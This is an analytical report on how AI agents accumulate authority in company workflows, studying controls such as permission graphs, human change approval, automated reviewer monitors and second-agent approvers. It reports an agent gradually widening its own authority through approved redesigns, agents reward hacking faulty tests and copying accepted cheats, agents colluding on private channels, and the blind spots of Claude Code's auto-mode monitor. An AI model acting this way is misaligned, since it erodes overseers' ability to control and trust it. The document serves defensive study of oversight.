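If the company checked the agent's permissions against its permission list, the agent would pass at every stage, because the list never gives it "release payment". Li and colleagues assume that having some permissions never implies having another, but this is false after the redesigns, because drafting a small payment is enough to get it released. The company should therefore use the graph to work out what each party can bring about, then test the policy on the result.

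Even that is not enough if authority changes over time. In another example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. Recording who performed each step of each order would prevent this, as would closing Bob's open orders before changing his permissions.

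### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

Parisel extends this kind of analysis to groups of agents and proposes least autonomy as a supplement to least privilege. The theory covers gatekeeping, in which an agent controls someone else's access, and composition, in which an agent extends its reach through other agents it can influence.

The calculation starts with a tree of the company's divisions, departments and resources. The distance between two actions on different resources is

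d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's worked example, two sensitive resources in different parts of Finance are about 0.055 apart. A resource in Finance and one in Engineering are 0.219 apart, and resources on opposite sides of the company can be 0.875 apart.

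Two agents "meet" if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because even a helper's reply can contain hidden instructions. When two agents meet through a shared resource, the analyst finds the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For a message channel, the analyst compares all their actions. If the distance reaches the company's chosen threshold θ, the analyst draws an arrow between them. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

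A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions that are further apart than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No pair of agents fails a test for collusion.

A pair of agents fails the collusion test if one controls the other's access and either can influence the other. It also fails if influence connects areas that the company wants to keep separate. In the worked example, one agent supplies evidence to another, which decides whether to release something the first agent wants. Both are well within the individual limit of 0.5, with a greatest distance of 0.219, but they fail as a pair because the agent seeking approval can influence its approver.

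The accounts-payable agent has the same relationship with the reviewers once it writes their instructions. Parisel's graph contains only agents, so the company would have to add its staff. Even then, the analysis would miss the problem at the example's threshold of 0.219, because accounts payable lies entirely within Finance, where the greatest possible distance is 0.0625. The analyst would draw no arrow, so the collusion test would never apply. A separate check for agents that approve their own access could catch the change to exceptions if somebody had recorded that the agent's label controls the release.

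Distance in the organisation is a poor guide because segregation of duties often separates people who sit a few desks apart. The company could lower the threshold, but would then get arrows between many colleagues who only share files. Parisel also acknowledges that the model leaves out time, the state of a workflow and conditional approvals, so it cannot represent the 30-day rule.

The calculation itself is easy to run. With 100 agents that can each take 50 actions, a direct calculation compares at most about 25 million pairs. Getting the inputs right, including which approvals control which resources, is harder, and Parisel leaves open how a company should collect and maintain them.

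### Two definitions of privilege escalation

Semantic privilege escalation also has an exact form. Let A be the effects that a user has authorised and I the effects the user intended. In symbols, the definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* is that a sequence of tool calls c₁, …, cₙ is an escalation if

effect(cᵢ) ⊆ A for every call, but effect(c₁ … cₙ) ⊄ I

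*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter standard for individual actions. It defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request, so an unnecessary look-up would count even if it were harmless.

Neither definition tells an analyst how to find the standard for comparison. One requires knowing the user's intention, and the other assumes an "oracle" that supplies the smallest set of actions. That set also changes with every redesign. The definition based on intention fits the invoice case better if the company replaces "intention" with a written list of outcomes it will not accept. An analyst can then look for those outcomes in the graph.

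### Procedures written in ordinary language

An analyst can get part of the graph from the payment system's settings. The rest is in staff handbooks and in prompts, which increasingly define how agents work. The instruction "check a new bank account against the supplier file" gives anyone who can edit that file some control over the payment, but it mentions neither permissions nor the agent. "Confirm unusual changes with the supplier" is even harder to map, because the link depends on what a reviewer considers unusual.

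*FAVA* (2026) proposes using a language model only to turn a task written in ordinary language into a structured list of permissions. A fixed program turns the list into a graph, and a solver, which is software for checking logical conditions, tests the graph against the company's policy. If new facts emerge while the agent is working, the system adds them and repeats the test before any action that has an effect. This is better than asking a model whether a task seems safe, but even a correct proof is of little use if the graph is wrong.

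Even a low error rate can hide a dangerous path. Suppose a model misses 2% of the links in a handbook, and its errors are independent. If the handbook contains 200 links, the graph will lack about four. A dangerous path with three links will be missing at least one about 6% of the time. An attacker who controls the agent could make this worse by having it write a procedure that the interpreting model is likely to misread.

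Even a perfect reading of the text can give the wrong graph. The handbook, for example, leaves out the clerk's telephone calls to suppliers and may include instructions that staff ignore.

### What a cautious over-estimate costs

An analyst can deal with this uncertainty by including every doubtful link in the graph, assuming that reviewers follow whatever instructions they receive, that messages carry influence in both directions, and that a vague clause permits everything it might permit. If the agent can't reach a forbidden outcome under these assumptions, it can't reach that outcome in reality, as long as the graph includes all the relevant people, programs and documents. Leaving out checks such as the telephone calls doesn't undermine this guarantee, because it only makes the estimate more pessimistic.

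The monitor that Zhang and Zhang describe overestimates for the same reason, and wrongly refusing an action doesn't weaken its limit on the agent.

A cautious graph, which includes doubtful links, produces more false alarms. In an invented example, a company considers 200 redesigns a year, four of which complete a dangerous path. The cautious graph flags all four, but also 30% of the harmless redesigns, so only four of its 63 alarms are real. A graph without the doubtful links flags two of the dangerous redesigns and 5% of the harmless ones, for a total of 12 alarms. If each alarm costs €500 to investigate, the cautious graph costs €25,500 more a year, which is worth the extra money if a missed path costs more than €12,750 on average. This assumes that investigators take all 63 alarms seriously.

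A company can reduce false alarms without taking more risk by changing the process to rule out doubtful links. For example, the payment system could take bank accounts from a protected copy of the supplier file that only the clerk can update, and only after confirming a new account. The agent could still correct addresses and tax numbers, and the analyst would no longer need to work out whether a correction could redirect a payment, but invoices with new bank details would again have to wait for the clerk.

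## Does human approval still work when agents write the proposals?

Calculating what a redesign would let an agent do is useful only if somebody can still refuse the redesign. Most companies rely on change approval for this. The finance manager in the invoice example could have refused but approved all four proposals.

Approvers can fail because they see so many requests that they stop reading them. They can also fail while paying full attention, if they judge each change in isolation and rely on the agent's account of it. Most of the evidence concerns overload, but the finance manager made only four decisions over many months, so overload wasn't the problem there.

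### How companies approve changes

A formal change begins with a written request. According to sysdesign-wiki's *CAB approval gate (anti-pattern)*, the request describes the intended change, its risks and a plan for reversing it (a rollback plan). Someone other than the author assesses the likely effects and accepts or rejects the request. Staff then release the approved change, watch for problems and roll it back if necessary.

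Many companies have a change advisory board decide on important changes. The board is a committee with members from departments such as operations, security and compliance. The lighter alternative is peer review, in which a colleague of the author reads and approves the change. Either can satisfy segregation of duties as regulations usually define it, which is that someone other than the author must approve the change.

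An agent that proposes a redesign can also write the risk assessment and the rollback plan, so everything the approver reads may come from the agent. Rollback is also less dependable for a procedure than for software. The manufacturer could restore the old handbook in minutes, but the clerk who telephoned suppliers may have left, and this wouldn't recover money already paid to a fraudster.

### Whether formal approval makes changes safer

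The best-known evidence on change approval comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google Cloud. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near technology for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* report. They reported how often their organisation released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the organisation recovered from failures, and what share of changes caused failures. The researchers sorted the answers into four levels of performance.

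Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. The researchers found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes. They did find support for the idea that it could cause more failures, because extra approvals slow releases down, so teams put more into each release, and large releases are riskier. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

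These figures are weaker evidence against formal approval than they look. A survey at one point in time can't show whether the approvals or the poor performance came first, and DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media, so the sample leans towards those who already knew DORA's favoured methods. Two of the four measures are about speed, so any approval step that takes time counts against a company almost by definition.

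The survey's biggest limitation for agents is how it defines failure. DORA counted a change as a failure if it degraded a service and needed a fix. All four changes in the invoice example would have counted as successes until a forged invoice arrived. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about whether outside approval stops fraud or a build-up of authority. The researchers do agree that nobody should control a process from end to end.

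DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and that sending every change through the same process leaves too little attention for the risky ones. DORA's 2019 report recommends combining peer review with automatic limits. For example, a system could block any change that raises computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. A company could also block changes that increase an agent's authority beyond a set limit.

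### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither figure shows that users reviewed badly. Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests, only half a percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. A reviewer who rejected 7% at random would match the 93% figure and catch only 7% of the dangerous requests. To judge a reviewer, a company has to know how many dangerous requests got through.

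Users respond differently to larger requests, and they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, since people also reject plans when they want something else built. Still, a workflow redesign is more like a plan than a single command, because it arrives less often and the approver can discuss it. A finance manager may well judge redesigns better than the figures for commands suggest.

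Experienced users are also more likely to let agents act without asking first. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had partly moved from checking actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The study itself, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that manual approval was the default setting. Part of the increase may therefore come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

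Some of those adjustments are privilege creep. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of the rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. 62% of users had switched off the permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. To avoid interruptions, these users gave the agent lasting authority, much as the finance manager did to avoid a three-day wait.

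### Measured error rates

Anthropic responded to the near-automatic approvals with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. This model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, the model reviews the action again with more careful reasoning. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

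To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 937. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

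| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86% |
| Auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The first four rows are Anthropic's own results, and Anthropic sells the product. Paid testers working on someone else's project also have less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the same evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

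The last row comes from a separate stress test, which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. The test used requests that left unclear how much the user had allowed. Auto mode evidently detects dangerous commands much better than it detects the limits of a user's permission. Anthropic's engineers saw the same weakness in the 52 real cases. In most of the misses they examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might, for example, treat approval of one action as covering a similar one. A workflow grows through the same kind of error, when an agent treats permission to correct one record as permission to correct records in general.

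Putting a person behind the automated reviewer would have helped very little in the planted-command study. The testers stopped six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. These testers were clicking through routine requests, and a second approval adds little when the approver is doing the same. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from human approval in other conditions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

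A company can test its approvers by planting proposals that would widen an agent's authority, as Weber and Taneja suggest doing with errors. The system would have to prevent planted proposals from taking effect. If an approver caught all of 20 planted proposals, the company could be 95% confident that the approver's catch rate was at least 86%.

### Review at twice the volume

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code). Its main estimates use the 564 developers active in at least three months.

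Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company was also growing, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the average load per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

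These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the two periods match, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a commented review rose by roughly two-thirds, so people did more real reviewing, but not enough to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

Reviewers still seem to have checked AI-written changes before approving them. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. The problem was the total amount of review work. Towards the end, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

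The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is somewhat reassuring. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and outages, and they treat this company, which set no limit on spending on AI tools, as close to a best case. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) summarizes DORA's later research as finding that AI raises throughput but often reduces stability. Reversals are an even poorer guide to whether agents are gaining authority, because developers are unlikely to reverse a change that works well, even if it gives an agent too much power.

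The evidence from public code repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat it. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before coding agents were in use, so these contributors already received less review than most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. It also found that changes from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster than those from core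 members, when ideally they would get through more slowly.

Spotify responded to a similar surge by strengthening what happens after release. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company revised its testing, live-system monitoring and rollback capacity. That makes sense for faults that cause visible errors. But authority that nobody has misused yet produces no error for monitoring to detect, so it has to be caught before release or found by a deliberate search.

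### Fifteen small steps

Companies often let small changes through without special review to save reviewers' attention. Suppose a company measures an agent's authority as a single number and requires special review only for a change that adds more than 5%. An agent can then keep gaining authority through a series of 5% increases without ever triggering that review.

| After change | Authority | Increase over the previous step | Increase over the original baseline |
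|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

At one such change a week, the agent's authority slightly more than doubles in fifteen weeks, because 1.05¹⁵ is about 2.08. If the company instead compares the agent's authority after each change with what it held before the first redesign, the second change already exceeds the limit.

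Keeping the 5% limit under this rule would send 14 of the 15 changes to special review, which defeats the purpose of having a limit. A better rule would allow growth of up to 25% between special reviews and show the total growth since the start at each one. The fifth, tenth and fifteenth changes would then go to special review, where the approver would see total increases of 28%, 63% and 108%. The approver could still approve all three, but nobody could later claim they didn't know about the total increase.

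Parkinson and colleagues use the same idea within a session. The penalty for a request depends on everything the agent currently holds, so the agent can't reduce the total by collecting a dangerous combination one small request at a time. Between sessions, though, the owner can raise the baseline. A company that did this would need to keep a copy of the first baseline, or the standard of comparison would rise along with the agent's authority.

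An agent's real authority can't be measured with one number. In the invoice example, a count of permissions would have missed three of the four changes. An agent could also lower its total while gaining authority, by giving up ten powers it never uses in exchange for one that matters. The comparison has to list what the agent can now cause that it couldn't at the start, and whose help it still needs. For the manufacturer, the list would have stayed short for months and then gained the entry "can redirect a supplier's payment without anyone's help".

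### Relying on the agent's reasons

The finance manager judged all four proposals on figures that the agent had selected. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it designed auto mode, and dealt with it by hiding the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions. The reviewer sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's messages, because the agent might argue, for instance, that the user had already approved the action. When the engineers tried including those messages along with the results of the agent's tools, the reviewer did worse on cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. When they hid the user's messages as well as the agent's, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

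This suggests that a company might first show the approver the original instruction to the agent and the change in what the agent can do, and give the agent's reasons only after the approver has formed a view. The approver still needs those reasons, because the merit of a redesign depends on them, whereas a command to delete a database looks bad on its own. But someone other than the agent could run the important queries on the event log and ask the people who do the work what the log leaves out.

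Parkinson and colleagues similarly recommend that when a request reaches an owner, the explanation should come from facts the credential-issuing system holds, such as the task and the powers requested, because an attacker may control the agent's own explanation.

Many human reviewers now also depend on AI to do the reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Reviewers may have no other way to keep up. But a manager who asks an agent to explain its own proposal gets no independent information about it, however clear the explanation is.

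### Showing the change in authority

A comparison of the old and new text is a poor basis for approving a redesign because it doesn't show how the agent's authority would change. For the proposal on small payments, it would show one changed line, which says that payments under €2,000 no longer need a reviewer. A statement of the change in authority would instead show that the agent could now get money sent to a false bank account without anyone's help, if it waited 30 days after changing the account. Software can generate such a statement from a graph of the process, if the graph is complete.

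In one incident at Anthropic, this comparison caught an excessive grant of access. Somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role granted far more access than requested. In a long configuration file, the role's name might have been the only visible sign of the extra access.

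Nobody appears to have tested whether approvers make better decisions about workflow redesigns when they see the change in authority. Parkinson and colleagues propose a related study that would compare explained, grouped requests with individual prompts and count how often owners approve malicious requests. There is a good argument for showing the change in authority, because approvers can't weigh something the proposal leaves out. But an approver under pressure to cut delays may read about the change and sign anyway.

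### Reserving people for changes that widen authority

If people review worse as requests pile up, a company should send them fewer. In the earlier example of 200 redesigns a year, the cautious graph flagged 63. Spending half an hour on each of the 200 takes 100 hours. Spending those 100 hours on only the 63 allows 95 minutes for each, long enough to telephone the clerk. Automatic tests could handle the other 137. He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to keep track of what people no longer look at.

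The method works only if changes are sorted correctly. If the agent decides which of its changes widen its authority, it is again deciding what counts as an exception. Sorting by type of operation also fails, because some of the most important changes look harmless. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the user's project without consulting the reviewing model, since the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Machine Heart reports that many risky changes in the stress test escaped review this way. Staff handbooks and other agents' prompts are also files, so a company that copied this rule would exempt from review the changes that most worry advocates of controlling procedures.

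### Expiry dates and rebuilding from nothing

An expiry date on a redesign forces someone to reconsider it under current conditions. If the rule allowing small payments without review had expired after six months, the manager might have reconsidered it when the agent already controlled the exceptions, and the danger would have been much easier to see.

Renewals can also become a habit, as the users who told Claude Code not to ask again suggest. The old check should therefore return automatically unless somebody renews the change. Expiry is expensive for procedures because the company must keep enough reviewers to do the old work again. A company could reasonably put expiry dates only on changes that remove a check or widen the agent's authority.

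A periodic rebuild of permissions goes further than an ordinary access review. In an ordinary review, people start from the current list and decide what to remove, so a permission stays if nobody questions it. In a rebuild, they start from an empty list and add only the permissions someone can justify. Claude Code's auto mode does a small part of this. When a user switches it on, Claude Code sets aside standing rules broad enough to let the agent run any program and keeps the narrow ones. This only suspends the accumulated authority, because the broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode.

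A rebuild for the accounts-payable agent would have to start from the purpose of the work, which is paying genuine suppliers on time. Starting from the current procedure would accomplish nothing, because that procedure requires every power the agent has. The company would have to ask how it would divide the work today if the agent had no powers, and someone other than the agent would have to answer. This is a lot of work, perhaps worth doing once a year for processes that move money, but it is the only one of these repairs that can undo a build-up of powers that every approver along the way considered reasonable.

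### Approving a stored proposal

A company should install exactly the text of a redesign that a person approved, as Jing's gate does with files. It could also require the redesign to pass automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues' foreign-trade assistant relies on the user's confirmation, and they contrast it with AutoRefine, which uses automatic checks at the same point. AutoRefine accepts a new rule or skill only if replaying past work shows that the change fixes the failures that prompted it and breaks nothing else. A company using this kind of check could include forged invoices among the past cases it replays.

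The company should also keep the agent's figures and predictions with the proposal, so that an auditor could check six months later whether the predicted savings occurred and whether the facts behind the approval still hold.

The stored proposal should record who controls each document and system it relies on, and the approval should lapse when that control passes to someone else. Otherwise an instruction to check new bank accounts against the supplier file would stay approved after the agent gained the power to edit that file.

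## Do two AI agents count as two independent parties?

A company short of human reviewers may ask a second agent to approve the redesigns that the first one proposes. This would satisfy many two-person rules, which require only that the records show two accounts and two decisions. But segregation of duties also assumes that two parties seldom make the same mistake on the same case, and that they find it hard to conspire because either might report the other.

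### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their mistakes are correlated, the share of bad changes that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of changes that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers who always miss the same changes. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

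| Correlation | Bad changes that both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second reviewer's independence can matter more than its skill. If the first reviewer misses 10% of bad changes, adding a careless but independent reviewer who misses half of all bad changes would reduce the share that both miss to 5%. That is slightly better than adding a skilled reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's. A company choosing an approver should therefore check how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches, as well as its overall score.

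The formula also gives only an average. A fraudster who knows what both reviewers tend to overlook can submit only that kind of item, and the second reviewer then adds no protection.

### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

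Each program first had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 joint failures. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

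Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't quite true on a computer with limited precision. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They also caution that their result covers one application and doesn't make voting useless.

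Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the trial cases. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 cases, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Both programs failed at least once in 158 pairs from different agent products, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs, which is a correlation of 1.

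Voting still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million, and groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. But one program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, so much of the gain probably came from outvoting it.

### Models from different developers

Buying the approving agent from a different developer gives a company some independence, but less than the separate brand names suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two of the most accurate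 models may therefore be a poor choice for a company that needs independent judgments.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An agent that approves workflow changes could accept a bad redesign for the same reason.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

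Giving the same model a different role does not make it an independent party. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when every version came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, where a company most needs a second opinion. The task was writing code, not reviewing it, but the result should worry a company whose "independent approver" is a second copy of the proposing agent told to be sceptical.

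The overlap may be complete when the relevant rule is obscure. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four AI reviewers looked for a violation of a specialised medical coding rule, and all four missed it in all five attempts. Two were built on models from the same developer, but the other two did no better. The clerk's telephone calls to suppliers were even more obscure because nobody had written them down, so ten agents reading the event log would all have missed them.

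Companies can at least measure the overlap between two models before choosing them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to estimate how many patterns two models' writing shares. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, even the most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The researchers haven't tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes approval safer. A more direct method is to give both candidates the same set of planted bad redesigns and count how many both approve.

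### How cheating spreads among agents

Those measurements treat correlation as fixed, but agents that read each other's work can become more alike. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

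Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged imitation. Rejection may remove the appearance of permission, but the record still shows later agents how to cheat. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and chose its label. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat.

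| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A cheat with the AI reviewer's label, nearly always "rejected" | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat in a live team's record | 94% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

Cheating could carry over to a new task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%, close to the comparison group's 32%. This is a good reason to start an approving agent in a new session instead of letting it continue the proposer's conversation.

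Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Early warnings from honest agents worked well. In one experiment without acceptance labels, a single warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 to 12 out of 80. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents copied it despite a warning.

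Agents did not cheat in every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and on a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a single bad test. Nobody has shown that agents copy a rejected workflow redesign in the same way. A cautious company could still keep rejected proposals in an archive open to auditors but not to the proposing agents. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the cheating from spreading.

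### Whether agents conspire

Fear of punishment discourages employees from conspiring but doesn't restrain agents, and a shared message channel makes it easy for agents to coordinate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents cooperative tasks, such as sharing out software repairs or arranging hospital transfers, and let two of them talk on a secret channel. Although the researchers didn't tell the pair to collude, most of the nineteen models showed some collusion, by the researchers' measures of what the agents wrote and did.

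Some of the private coordination sounds fairly innocent. In one published example, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplication. Agents also often wrote messages planning to collude, then acted normally. So the experiment is better evidence that agents will use a private channel than that they will plot a fraud. But an approver that privately agrees with the proposer on what to approve is no longer an independent check, even if their conversation is friendly.

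An error can also spread without any collusion, because each agent treats the other's statement as confirmation. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim takes hold in a group of agents. For two agents that read each other's output, their condition for a small error to grow is simply

β > δ

where β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from the other in one round, and δ is the chance that it drops a claim it has already adopted. In the researchers' main fits to groups with different structures, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ never exceeded 0.025. Letting a proposer and an approver exchange drafts until they agree therefore seems a bad idea. Xie and colleagues built a filter that traces each claim to its origin, so that repetition doesn't pass for evidence, and it prevented the error from taking over in at least 89% of runs.

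The manufacturer in the invoice example can address both problems because it controls both agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this "singular governance" and distinguish it from cases where an organisation's agents deal with agents that belong to others. The manufacturer can remove the private channel, limit the approver to sending a decision and its reasons, and log both, but it couldn't impose those terms on a supplier's agent.

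### When a second agent does help

A second agent can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had several models review them. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those with a review by another developer's model raised the figure to 56.7%, though that still left more than two in five errors undetected. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from the reviewer's ability as from its being a different model. A weaker outside model scored no higher than the original one.

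Repeated readings by one model catch fewer defects than the same number of independent readings would. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI auditor look for defects in programs that had already passed their visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs and eight readings caught 30.0%. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defective program, eight would have caught about 60%.

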